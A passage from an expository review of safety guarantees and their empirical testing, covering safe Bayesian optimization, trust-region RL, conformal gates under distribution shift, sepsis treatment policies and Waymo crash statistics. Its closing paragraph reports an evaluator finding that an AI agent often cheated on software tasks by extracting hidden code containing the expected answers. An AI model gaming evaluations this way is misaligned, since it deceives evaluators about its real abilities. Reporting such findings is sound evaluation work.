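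A stricter guarantee also lowers performance. Halving the budget raises the guaranteed return to 25.5, but after a million steps the worst-1-percent results fall to 30.9 with Hoeffding's inequality and 33.2 with the Bernstein bound. Reducing δ to 0.001 lowers them much less, to 31.9 and 34.9, because δ appears only inside a logarithm.

DUIPI's bound is much tighter. At 500,000 steps it is half a point below the worst runs and well above the baseline. But DUIPI replaces the variance calculation with a linear approximation, ignores most correlations between errors, and assumes that values follow a normal distribution. In the first comparison, it seemed to estimate the variance poorly in the same task. Scholl and colleagues also had to modify it, because the original could choose actions that never appeared in the log. Its bounds held in this experiment, but no theorem establishes how often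 they would hold elsewhere.

Even Adv-Soft-SPIBB may not have met the conditions of its theorem. The proof requires independent returns for each state-action pair, but the logs are single long trajectories.

### SafeOpt with and without the right constants

In SafeOpt's theorem, the width β of the confidence bounds depends on a limit on the score function's norm, but most implementations set β to a constant such as 2.

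Fiedler and colleagues tested both choices on 100 random functions of one variable, each with a norm of 10. They set the safety threshold slightly below each function's average, so that part of the range was unsafe. They made 10,000 runs of 20 trials each on every function. The final performance in the table is the function's value at the best setting found, scaled so that 0 percent is the safety threshold and 100 percent is the function's maximum.

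| Version | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst function | Runs that never got started | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, norm set to 2.5 | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, true norm of 10 | 0 | 0 | 30.4% | 82.5% |
| SafeOpt, norm set to 20 | 0 | 0 | 68.3% | 76.7% |
| LoSBO | 0 | 0 | 0.02% | 90.9% |

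On the worst function, 2,862 of the 10,000 runs broke the safety limit with β = 2, and 1,338 did with the norm set to a quarter of its true value. The user had set δ to 1 percent, and the theorem guarantees at most that rate on every function separately. The second result is 13 times the guaranteed maximum. An experiment that reported only averages would have missed this failure, because the average rate was 0.86 percent.

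Fiedler and colleagues also measured how often the bounds with β = 2 failed to contain the function somewhere. This happened in 27 percent of data sets on average, with a standard deviation of 39 percentage points between functions, so β = 2 works for some functions and fails often for others. The data came from only a quarter of the range over which they checked the bounds, so some of the failures probably occurred where there was no data nearby.

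When the algorithm used the true norm and the theorem's formula, as the theorem requires, no violation occurred in a million runs, although the guarantee allows up to 10,000. Almost a third of the runs never got started, because the confidence intervals were too wide for the algorithm to certify enough as safe. Doubling the norm for caution raised that share to two thirds. Fiedler and colleagues knew the true norm only because they had built the functions themselves.

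### Doing without the norm

LoSBO, their alternative, certifies a new setting if

measured score − E − L × distance ≥ threshold,

where E is the largest possible measurement error and L is the steepest possible slope. For the cart's brakes, a measured score of 2, an E of 0.2, an L of 5 and a threshold of 0 certify everything within 0.36 units. The proof takes one line. The true score at the tried setting is at least the measured score minus E, and it cannot fall faster than L per unit of distance. If both limits are right, every trial is safe, with no failure probability at all.

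The constant β then affects only which certified setting the algorithm tries next, so a bad choice can waste trials but does not affect their safety. Fiedler and colleagues used β = 2 and got the best performance in the table. They have no proof that LoSBO finds the best setting it can safely reach, and they suspect that it explores poorly in some cases, though they observed no such case.

The proof rules out violations if L and E are right. The researchers computed L from the test functions and added 10 percent, so the experiment shows how well LoSBO performs when an engineer knows the slope, but not whether she can find it out. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, suggest taking L from physical knowledge or detailed simulations and leave practitioners to judge the assumptions case by case. The noise limit can also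 be a problem, because normally distributed noise has no maximum. If the engineer sets E to three standard deviations, there is a 2.7 percent chance that at least one of 20 measurements is too high by more than E, and LoSBO may then classify a dangerous setting as safe.

Other researchers keep the norm and estimate it from the trials. The norm of the fitted curve is usually too low to serve as the upper limit. In *PACSBO*, Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024) generate thousands of random functions that pass close to the observed scores. They average the norms of these functions and add a margin from Hoeffding's inequality for the error in the average. In an example with a true norm of 1, the estimate was 5.71 after 5 trials, 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50.

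The result is high enough with probability 1 − δ if the true norm does not exceed the average norm of all the functions the generator could produce. Whether this assumption holds depends on the generator, because its user limits the size of the functions' coefficients. Tokmak and colleagues note that the assumption can fail when the true norm is very large, there are few trials and the limit on the coefficients is too low. They left proving the safety of the whole algorithm to future work.

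*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) supplies such a proof for a new version. This version sorts the norms of 1,000 random functions and uses one near the top as its estimate, rather than averaging them. At the paper's settings, it may discard nearly 80 of the largest norms. With 99 percent confidence over the draw of the random functions, the estimate is high enough with probability at least 90 percent. The proof therefore guarantees that all trials are safe with probability at least 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89 percent. This allows violations in up to 11 percent of runs, compared with the 1 percent that Fiedler and colleagues allowed.

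In a test on 200 functions, the norm estimate was too low for two, well within the permitted 10 percent. But the test functions came from a method much like the generator's own, so the test provides little evidence about other kinds of functions. The proof assumes that the true norm and the random functions' norms are independent draws from the same distribution. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has access to the distribution of the true function, and that their generator in effect imposes a prior. They reply that a norm limit fixed in advance also imposes prior knowledge, and that their estimate at least improves with data.

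The method stayed safe on six simulated control tasks. On the same tasks, SafeOpt often broke the safety limit when the guess for the norm was low, and mostly explored too little or stopped early when the guess was high. The method is probably a better way to choose the norm than guessing. Still, an engineer who could not state a bound on the norm now has to trust a distribution over functions, which may be just as hard to check.

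### Whether trust regions explain the success of TRPO and PPO

Schulman and colleagues' bound guarantees improvement only for tiny policy changes, but their practical algorithm, TRPO, makes much larger ones. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a simpler successor, is widely used to train robots, game players and language models. *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient* (Wang, Zhang and Gao, 2025) examines whether these algorithms work because they keep each policy change small.

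TRPO stays within its trust region by shrinking each step until the average KL divergence over the sampled states is within its limit. However, Wang and colleagues point out that it aims for the largest step allowed, while the theorem favours the smallest. This happens because TRPO maximises a linear approximation of the surrogate, and the maximum of a linear function always lies on the edge of the permitted region.

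PPO instead uses a clipped objective to limit the ratio between the new and old probabilities of each sampled action, typically to between 0.8 and 1.2. Moving a ratio further outside this range brings no gain, but clipping does not pull it back once a large step has carried it outside. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, Wang and colleagues found that standard PPO, which makes ten passes over each batch of data, consistently moved ratios outside this range. Engstrom and colleagues had reported such violations in 2020. PPO with a single pass stayed within the range, as did vanilla policy gradient, an older method without a trust region, but both scored lower than standard PPO.

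Even if PPO kept all probability ratios within its limits of 0.8 and 1.2, the theorem would not guarantee improvement. At most 10 percent of the probability would move in any state. At γ = 0.99, the total-variation form of the bound would then subtract 396ε from a surrogate gain of at most 20ε.

Wang and colleagues credit the success of TRPO and PPO to better value estimates. An agent judges an action by comparing the return that followed with the state's expected value, which a second network learns. Vanilla policy gradient updates that network only once per pass over the data. Common implementations of TRPO update it 5 to 80 times per batch, and PPO's repeated passes over small portions of the data have a similar effect. When Wang and colleagues made PPO use whole batches on Hopper, its value estimates were very inaccurate and it failed to find a good policy.

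That comparison also reduced the number of policy updates, so it can't separate the two causes. A better test adds value updates to vanilla policy gradient without changing the policy updates. Wang and colleagues report that this method matched or beat PPO on all the standard simulated control tasks they tried. The explanation based on value updates fits a gap in the theory, since the trust-region theorems assume the advantages are known and don't cover errors in estimating them. If that explanation is right, the good practical record of TRPO and PPO is not evidence for the trust-region guarantee.

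### Measuring the gap between two bounds

When an upper bound on a violation rate is high, the policy may be dangerous or there may be too few data. A lower bound helps to distinguish these cases. The observed rate is 2 percent both for 2 violations in 100 runs and for 20 in 1,000, but the exact two-sided 95 percent interval is 0.2 to 7.0 percent for the first and 1.2 to 3.1 percent for the second.

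In *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, Prashant and Easwaran (2026) use both bounds for barrier certificates, which are functions that mark a region of states from which the system stays safe. Control engineers traditionally prove such a certificate from the equations of motion. Prashant and Easwaran have no equations, so they estimate the region from sampled runs. They label whole runs, rather than single states, as safe or unsafe, which lets them include rules such as a limit on a vehicle's average speed.

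Prashant and Easwaran compute a strict region for a low violation level, ε₁, and a larger region for a higher level, ε₂, each with a stated confidence. States in the larger region but outside the strict one are "tentatively unsafe". A generative network that has learned to compress the observed states then produces new tentatively unsafe states, and the agent trains on them. They report that in simulated tasks this narrowed the gap between the bounds much more effectively than random disturbances or random exploratory actions did.

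A narrow gap means the estimate is precise, but both levels could still be high. The guarantee also assumes that all starting states are safe and that the sampled runs represent those in deployment. The extra training changes the policy and starts from generated states, so the final policy needs a new certificate based on fresh runs from its usual starting states.

### Ranking policies from a log

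A developer who cannot run a new policy has to estimate its return from another policy's log, which researchers call off-policy evaluation. In 2019, Voloshin and colleagues compared many estimators in thousands of simulated experiments. The best estimator depended on conditions such as the horizon and the difference between the two policies, so they gave guidelines for choosing one. In 2021, Fu and colleagues published the DOPE benchmark, which contains logs and sets of policies whose true returns they had measured in simulation. It scores an estimator on its average error, on how well its ranking of the policies matches the true ranking, and on the regret from picking the policies it ranks highest.

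These scores can favor different estimators. Suppose three cart policies have true returns of 9.2, 9.5 and 9.8. An estimator that adds 3 to each return ranks them perfectly, although 12.8 is more than any policy can achieve. Another estimator gives 9.6, 9.5 and 9.4, so its average error is below 0.3 but its ranking is backwards. A developer who only wants to pick a candidate for further testing can use the first estimator. To show that a policy is no worse than the baseline, she needs a valid bound on the error, which neither a good ranking nor a small average error on other tasks provides.

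### What simulation can and cannot show

Simulators are useful for exposing false guarantees. If a bound fails more often than δ allows over many repetitions, some condition of the theorem does not hold, as with β = 2. Supporting a guarantee takes more work. By the rule of three, researchers need about three million repetitions without a failure to support a failure probability of one in a million, and they have to collect a new data set and train a new policy for each repetition.

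The result also depends on the test cases. Fiedler and colleagues generated functions in two ways, one of which gave bumpier functions on which SafeOpt performed slightly worse, even with the right norm. A hundred functions from two generators cannot represent every function that the theorem covers. For the same reason, a bound that looks loose in one task may be nearly exact in another. In Wet Chicken, a task about a boat on a small river, the theorem for Adv-Soft-SPIBB gives a very conservative bound, but that caution may be necessary in other environments.

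Experiments in simulation cannot show that engineers will know the constants a theorem needs. Scholl and colleagues knew the largest possible return in Wet Chicken, and Fiedler and colleagues could look up the norm and slope of every function. A hospital with a real cart would have to get such constants another way.

Experiments on hardware avoid this problem but allow few repetitions. Tokmak and colleagues tuned the balancing controller of a real pendulum with both versions of their method, using 15 trials for the first and 30 for the second, and no trial was unsafe. The guarantee concerns the probability that a run contains any unsafe trial, so each run counts as one observation. After one run without an unsafe trial, the exact upper bound on that probability at δ = 0.05 is 95 percent.

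## Experiments that change the conditions after certification

In the tests above, the boat's river and the functions that SafeOpt explored stayed the same after the researchers computed a bound. Deployed agents encounter new patients, different requests and changed software settings. The theorems for changing environments require a known density ratio, a limit on drift or quick feedback, and a user may have none of these. In several experiments from 2026, researchers trained or calibrated an agent under one set of conditions and then tested it under another.

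### One training patient, nine new ones

In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) trained agents that recommend insulin doses and meals to simulated people with diabetes. Blood glucose should stay between 70 and 180 mg/dL, and low values are more immediately dangerous than high ones. The agent receives data on glucose readings, doses and meals, but not on how sensitive a patient is to insulin or how fast the patient absorbs it.

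The study tests eight safe-learning algorithms, among them CPO and versions of TRPO and PPO that penalize costs, on three types of diabetes (type 1 with an insulin pump, type 2 with a pump, type 2 without) and three age groups, which makes 72 combinations. In each combination, the agent trained on one patient for 5 million steps and then treated nine other patients from the same group for seven simulated days. The results are averages over three random seeds.

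| Algorithm | Time in range, training patients | Time in range, unseen patients | Gain from filter, type 1 | Gain from filter, type 2 with pump | Gain from filter, type 2 without pump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | +4.7 | +13.5 | +5.2 |
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | −0.2 | +4.2 | +3.7 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | +3.1 | +3.5 | +5.4 |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | +7.8 | +8.0 | +11.8 |
| PPO-Lag | 85.3% | 75.2% | +8.1 | +14.2 | +4.5 |
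| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | +6.9 | +12.7 | +0.9 |
| TRPO-Lag | 82.8% | 74.4% | +5.8 | +4.1 | +0.7 |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | −0.1 | +2.0 | +2.9 |

Kwon and colleagues give two example targets, more than 80 percent of the time in range and a value below 5 on a clinical risk index. All of the eight algorithms except PCPO met both targets on the training patients, but none of those seven met either on unseen patients. With CPO, time outside the range rose from about 3 hours a day to 5.6.

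These results are consistent with the theorems, because the theory behind CPO concerns one environment and each agent had trained on one patient. A developer who wants a certificate for new patients has to sample patients, just as the cart's manufacturer has to sample hospitals.

### A filter with a conditional guarantee

Kwon and colleagues then put a filter between the policy and the patient. For each dose that the policy favours, a neural network adapted to the patient's recent records forecasts glucose over the next two hours. The filter makes a dose less likely if the forecast drops below 80 mg/dL or comes too close to 180. When glucose is already below 60, the filter steers the choice towards carbohydrates and away from insulin.

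On average across the eight algorithms, the filter added 4.5 points of time in range for type 1, 7.8 for type 2 with a pump and 4.4 for type 2 without one. The gains of 13 to 14 points in the paper's abstract are only for CPO and PPO-Lag in type 2 with a pump. For PPO-Lag in type 1, low-glucose events fell from 13.3 to 4.0 percent. A simple rule that suspends insulin at low readings reduced them slightly further, to 3.5 percent, but raised high-glucose events from 2.0 to 14.2 percent.

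The filter has its own theorem. If, with probability at least 1 − α, the forecast never exceeds the true glucose by more than ε during the two hours, then any dose whose forecast stays above 70 + ε keeps the true value at 70 or higher with the same probability. The proof is a simple subtraction, but the premise is hard to establish. A threshold of 80 makes ε equal to 10, about twice the network's forecast error of 4.4 on held-out days. On unseen patients, the mean absolute error ranged from 8 mg/dL for adults with type 2 diabetes to 30 for children with type 1, and exceeded 10 in five of the nine groups. Since the theorem concerns the largest overestimate in two hours and not the average error, α is probably large for those five groups.

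The filter that ran in the simulator also differs from the one in the theorem. It ignores the forecasts while glucose is between 60 and 80, because small noise in that range made it overreact, and it penalizes doses without forbidding them. The mildest penalty divides a dose's odds by 148, so a dose that the policy chose 99 percent of the time is still chosen about 40 percent of the time. The gains in the table are therefore evidence that forecasting helps, but the theorem does not certify them.

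### A different mix of requests

A valid repair exists for some shifts. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied gates that answer a request only when a score is high enough. It certified that at least 90 percent of the answers given are right, and then changed the requests. The shift tests used CLINC150, a collection of user requests with 150 known purposes and some "out-of-scope" requests that fit none of them. They ran each of five trained models through eleven scenarios, 30 times per scenario.

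The certification data came from a pool in which 6.25 percent of requests were out of scope. When Priye and colleagues raised that share to 30 percent, the precision of the unchanged gate fell to 75.3 percent, so it gave wrong answers about 2.5 times as often as the certificate allowed. The new mix alone can produce a drop of this size, because it multiplies the odds of meeting an out-of-scope request by 6.4. A gate with 95 percent precision whose errors all came from such requests would fall to about 75 percent. A share of 30 percent is not far-fetched, since the collection's own official test set has 18.18 percent.

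| Change | Repair | Precision of answers | Share of requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% out of scope | Exact reweighting | 0.935 | 45.5% |
| 30% out of scope | Estimated reweighting | 0.867 | 68.7% |
| 5% of confident correct answers become wrong | Fresh labels | 0.913 | 51.7% |
| 10% of confident correct answers become wrong | Fresh labels | No certificate | 0% |

With exact reweighting, the gate met the 0.90 target again but declined more than half of all requests. Exact reweighting also required the true shares of the two kinds of request, which the experimenters knew because they had set them. When a classifier estimated the ratios from the data, the gate answered many more requests but missed the target. An operator who could see only how many requests each version answered would probably prefer the version with estimated ratios.

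### Different answers to the same requests

In the last two rows of the table, Priye and colleagues left the requests unchanged but turned some confident correct answers into errors. The density ratio is then 1 for every request, so reweighting does not change the threshold. New labels show which answers are now wrong. At the 5 percent level, using them brought precision back to 0.913, and the gate answered about half of the requests.

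At the 10 percent level, no repetition produced a certificate, so refusing every request was correct, though not useful. More labels would hardly have helped, because a 10 percent limit on errors leaves no margin when a tenth of the confident answers are wrong.

An operator has to notice such a change before paying for new labels. The monitor in the study labelled 5 percent of traffic and checked two signals at 40 checkpoints, with a correction for the repeated looks. Within 2,000 probes it detected only 11.3 percent of shifts at the 2.5 percent level. Labelling 5 percent of 2,000 requests yields 100 labels, and a rise in the error rate from 5 to 7.5 percent adds two or three errors to those on average, an increase that often occurs by chance. A monitor that reacted to two extra errors would raise false alarms constantly, so detecting shifts sooner requires labelling more of the traffic.

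### A robot outside its calibrated noise

*BOKBO* (Singh, Happi and colleagues, 2026) tests a gate for simulated robot arms under several kinds of change. The robot's policy plans a movement, a program adds random noise to make several variants, and a scorer picks the best one. The robot would normally carry out that variant even if all of them were bad. BOKBO adds a small network that predicts whether the chosen movement will exceed a force limit, and the robot abstains if the network's output is above a threshold set by conformal risk control. Without the gate, 8.6 percent of movements exceeded the force limit, compared with a target of 5 percent.

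| Change after calibration | Median violation rate | Data splits within 5% | Movements carried out | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7% | 86% | 78% | 70% |
| Higher policy temperature | 4.1% | 81% | 71% | 62% |
| Five other objects | 3.8% | 78% | 69% | 61% |
| A different set of tasks | 4.4% | 79% | 72% | 66% |
| Noise of 0.25, calibrated up to 0.20 | 8.7% | 34% | 84% | 59% |

In the results of Singh and colleagues, the limit survived three shifts. They write that it survived four, but the fourth success is the unshifted case. Their claim also refers only to the median across data splits. Under the three shifts, 19 to 22 percent of the splits had a violation rate above 5 percent, compared with 14 percent without a shift.

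With stronger noise, the median violation rate exceeded the limit just above the calibrated range, reaching 5.4 percent at a noise level of 0.21 and 11.2 percent at 0.30. The robot also abstained less often at 0.25 than under the calibration conditions, so the gate would have seemed more confident to an operator watching the abstention rate. Under the other three shifts the robot abstained more often, which probably helped keep violations down.

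The network did poorly in two further tests. After training on seven of the ten tasks, it had median violation rates of 5.2, 5.7 and 9.4 percent on the other three. Singh and colleagues count two of these as successes, although all three are above 5 percent. When they applied the network to another robot policy without retraining, the limit held in only 42 percent of splits.

Even without a shift, the calibration guarantees less than the theorem states. The theorem limits the share of unsafe movements among those carried out, but the calibration formula, like CORA's for phone agents, limits them as a share of all decisions. If the robot carries out 78 percent of movements, a 5 percent limit therefore allows 6.4 percent of those to be unsafe.

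### Slack in place of a theorem

The robot gate's theorem assumes exchangeable decisions, so it does not cover the three shifts in which the median stayed within the limit. The median did so because it started at 2.7 percent, 2.3 points below the limit, and each shift raised it by only 1.1 to 1.7 points. Part of that margin came from the small calibration set. With 75 calibration decisions, the formula allows at most two violations, or 2.7 percent. With 375, it would allow 17, or 4.5 percent, leaving less room for a later shift.

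An operator could create slack on purpose by calibrating to a stricter limit, but abstentions and the amount of data restrict how strict that limit can be. At a limit of 1 percent, the robot carried out nothing, because 75 decisions cannot support any limit below 1.3 percent.

The slack was often larger in a medical application. In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) calibrated software that checks language-model summaries of medical texts. It marks summary sentences that the source may not support, and source sentences that the summary may have wrongly left out, so that a clinician can review them. The limits allow 15 percent of documents to contain an unmarked unsupported sentence, and an average of 15 percent of the omissions in a document to go unmarked. Over 100 random splits of each of five data sets, the first rate averaged between 5.7 and 12.8 percent and the second between 2.0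 and 10.4 percent. Bedi and colleagues attribute the gap for omissions to the requirement that the guarantee hold with 95 percent confidence, not only on average.

Random splits keep the two halves of the data alike, so these rates show how much slack there is before anything changes. How much change this slack can absorb depends on the new cases. Suppose a hospital starts to send in a new kind of document, and 30 percent of these contain an unmarked unsupported sentence. The overall rate passes 15 percent once the new kind makes up 13 percent of all documents in the data set with the least slack, or 38 percent in the one with the most. The hospital cannot calculate these shares in advance because it does not know what percentage of the new documents will contain such a sentence.

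The source of the error labels did change between calibration and a later check. GPT-5 had labelled the calibration documents, and the guarantee holds only for labels produced the same way. Clinicians then labelled 46 documents, and the software had marked 88 percent of the unsupported sentences they found, compared with 83 to 95 percent under GPT-5's labels, depending on the data set. No theorem covers this change, but it did little visible harm in this small sample.

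The caution gives clinicians more to read. On the three data sets with the longest documents, the software selected 62 to 72 percent of the source sentences for them to check for omissions. For a new setting, Bedi and colleagues advise recalibrating on representative local documents rather than relying on slack.

### The price of a new certificate

Fresh labels work for any kind of shift, provided that conditions then stay stable for a while. The number needed depends mostly on how close the new error rate is to the limit. Priye and colleagues calculate it for a 10 percent limit on errors, δ = 0.05 and an 80 percent chance of obtaining the certificate. If the true error rate is 5 percent, one gate needs 179 labelled answers. Fifty gates for separate groups of requests need 450 each, or 22,500 in total. If a shift raises the error rate to 9 percent, all fifty gates still meet the limit, but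 certifying them takes 13,407 labelled answers each, or about 670,000 in total, which few operators could collect.

Recalibrating the medical software takes at least 19 documents at its usual settings, because 0.85¹⁹ is just below 0.05. With only 19, a single missed omission can prevent certification, and the software then marks every sentence in the source. The glucose filter needs a record of the patient's recent glucose but no new safety labels. It raised the computing time of an evaluation from 2–11 seconds to 84–434 seconds.

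The researchers chose all of these shifts, and their choices shaped the results. Kwon and colleagues might have found a smaller gap if they had trained each agent on ten patients instead of one. The robot gate's record would look better with a noise test at 0.20 and worse with one at 0.30. The evidence is also recent and mostly comes from simulators and stored data sets. The diabetes study appeared at ICML in 2026, and the other three are preprints. Surviving three shifts out of four does not imply a 75 percent chance of surviving the next one, because the four were not a random sample of the changes that robots meet in use.

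## Evidence from clinics, roads and deployed language-model agents

Researchers using simulators and stored data can choose each distribution shift and repeat each test, but hospitals, taxi operators and AI evaluators usually each have a single record, from conditions that nobody can repeat. They mostly publish a rate with an interval around it, or an estimate from old records, and much of the dispute is about what they counted.

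### A sepsis policy judged from hospital records

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors treat the infection and give intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. In 2018, Komorowski and colleagues introduced the AI Clinician, a policy learned from intensive-care records for choosing the doses of fluids and vasopressors. It assigns each patient to one of 750 states and picks one of 25 dose combinations every four hours.

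Off-policy evaluation, which used hospital records and required treating no one, gave the AI Clinician a higher estimated return than the doctors. *Learning dynamic treatment strategies for coronary heart diseases by artificial intelligence* summarises a simpler comparison that also favoured it. The AI Clinician recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave, and survival was best among patients whose actual doses came closest to its recommendations.

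Both kinds of evidence have known weaknesses. Gottesman, Johansson, Komorowski and colleagues (2018) warned in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* that high-variance estimators and confounders can make a treatment policy look better than it is.

The variance arises because few patients received the policy's recommended treatment at every step. Suppose doctors choose the recommended dose combination half the time, and a patient stays for ten four-hour steps. Only one patient in 1,024 then matches the policy throughout. About ten of 10,000 patients would match, and if two of those ten died, the exact 95 percent interval for mortality would be 2.5 to 55.6 percent. The evaluator can soften the policy so that it sometimes picks other doses, which gives partial matches some weight, but the estimate then describes the softened policy, not the original.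 *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) also notes that medical records cover only some of the possible states and actions.

A confounder is a hidden cause of both the treatment and the outcome. Suppose 100 mildly ill and 100 severely ill patients look the same in the records, although doctors at the bedside can tell them apart. Mortality is 5 percent among the mildly ill and 40 percent among the severely ill, whatever the dose. The policy recommends a low dose for everyone, and doctors give it to 90 of the mild cases and 30 of the severe ones. Patients who received the recommended dose then have a mortality of 14 percent, and the others 36 percent. The policy appears to reduce mortality even though the dose makes no difference. More records of the same kind would make the estimate more precise without removing this bias.

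Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) examined the AI Clinician's recommendations for individual patients and asked whether it had learned optimal treatment. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied with additional details and figures, and maintained that their system had shown how reinforcement learning can make useful recommendations from intensive-care data. Yu and Huang (2023), in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, still described evaluating learned sepsis policies as a severe challenge.

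A randomised trial avoids both problems, because chance decides who gets the policy's doses. The largest benefits claimed from hospital records also need the fewest patients to test. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a study of how clinicians respond to advice based on the AI Clinician, cites an estimate that sepsis treatment models could cut mortality from about 13 to about 5 percent. A trial with 200 patients in each group would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop that large. For a drop from 13 to 12 percent, the same chance would require about 17,000 patients in each group.

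### 275 million miles without a death

Driverless cars produce direct evidence, because the policy under evaluation is the one that drives. The difficulty is that people rarely die on the road. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If deaths occur independently at a constant rate r per mile, the probability of driving m miles without one is e^(−rm). Setting this to 0.05 gives

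m = ln(20) / r = 3.00 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculate in *Driving to Safety* that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that their fatality rate is no higher than that of human drivers. This is the rule of three applied to miles instead of runs. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. One death during the test raises the requirement to 435 million miles, and two raise it to 578 million.

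A car that is safer than human drivers can easily fail this test. A car with half the human death rate has a 22 percent chance of covering 275 million miles without a death, and one with a tenth of the human rate has a 74 percent chance. Reliably demonstrating that a car is 20 percent safer than human drivers takes more than 10 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot provide sufficient evidence about deaths and injuries before release.

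Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has now covered nearly the distance in the formula. Its *Safety Impact* reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. The record includes at least one death. According to the news report *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo in September 2025, fell into the road and died after another car hit him. His death belongs in a count of all fatal crashes involving a Waymo, but probably not in a count of deaths that Waymo caused. With one death, the upper bound is 1.75 deaths per 100 million miles, well above 1.09. Even if no deaths were counted, the bound would be 1.10. Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison of fatalities.

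### What Waymo's mileage can settle

Less severe crashes happen often enough to compare with the human benchmark. The counts below follow from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals use the exact Poisson method, which assumes that crashes are independent and occur at a constant rate, and they don't include uncertainty in the human benchmark.

| Outcome, 271.3 million miles | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
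|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

Chance is therefore unlikely to explain any of these reductions. Uncertainty in the human benchmark matters more. Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for crashes that people don't report to the police, which it assumes are 32 percent of injury crashes. Without this correction, the first reduction would be 74 percent, which is outside the interval. The correction is reasonable, but the interval does not account for uncertainty about how many crashes go unreported.

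*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), supports the direction of the result. It found that Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer crashes of the kind that people would normally report to the police. The study covers about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024, and Jacobs's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. These figures imply about 64 Waymo crashes and an interval of roughly 60 to 76 percent for the reduction. The researchers had to judge which crashes a person would have reported, and they kept only 22 percent of the 736 crashes that operators of automated vehicles had filed. The interval reflects sampling error but not mistakes in that judgement. For Waymo's true rate to be as high as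 the human one, the researchers would have had to wrongly exclude more than two thirds of its reportable crashes.

The mix of crash types is a poor guide to how often each type happens. Rear-end crashes make up 17 percent of the injury crashes expected of human drivers and 48 percent of Waymo's. Yet Waymo had 88 of them against an expected 169, so the rate fell by about half while the share nearly tripled. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) explains that a crash type's share falls only if its rate falls by more than the overall crash rate. Jacobs reports that a larger share of Waymo's crashes than of human drivers' happened in the dark. For the same reason, this does not show that Waymo crashes more often in the dark than people do.

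### Other cities and other drivers

Waymo's pooled rate is an average over five areas with different crash rates. The company reports 0.56 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 0.86 in Los Angeles. At δ = 0.05, the Phoenix miles alone give an upper bound of 0.71, which probably does not hold in Los Angeles. The human benchmarks differ even more, from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco, so one city can have both a higher Waymo rate than another and a larger reduction relative to its human benchmark.

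A perfect record in a new city can be very weak evidence of safety. Waymo lists a 100 percent reduction in serious-injury crashes for Atlanta, where it had driven 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would have had about 1.9 such crashes over that distance, with a 15 percent chance of having none. The upper bound on Waymo's rate there is 0.35 per million miles, above the human rate of 0.22.

Comparisons within a city also depend on the outcome and benchmark chosen. Waymo reports 90 percent fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. For police-reportable crashes in earlier years, ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports reductions of 35 percent in San Francisco, 76 percent in Phoenix and 71 percent in Los Angeles, and a 4 percent increase in the small Austin sample. Waymo weights its benchmark towards the parts of each city where its cars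 drive most, which tend to have more crashes. The two San Francisco figures do not contradict each other, because they differ in outcome, period and benchmark.

Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be smaller against a stricter comparison group, because the benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. If attentive, sober drivers had half the average injury-crash rate, the reduction compared with them would be 64 percent instead of 82. Nobody can compute the real figure, because no one records how many miles people drive while attentive. Insurance claims allow a comparison with drivers of the newest cars, which have better safety equipment. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that over 25.3 million Waymo miles, bodily-injury claims were 92 percent lower than for drivers overall and 90 percent lower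 than for this group.

These figures describe past miles on surface streets and do not guarantee the safety of future driving. Waymo excludes freeways from the comparison because it has too few miles there. To decide whether a release is safe enough, the company relies on what it calls a safety case, a structured argument with evidence from tests and stated acceptance criteria. Outsiders can recompute Waymo's intervals because it publishes its crashes and mileage. As IIHS notes, other operators release little or no mileage data, and the United States has no national requirement to do so. Without that data, nobody outside those companies can calculate their crash rates or put bounds on them.

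### When evaluators disagree about the score

Evaluators of language-model agents can count runs exactly, but they must decide what counts as a success. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

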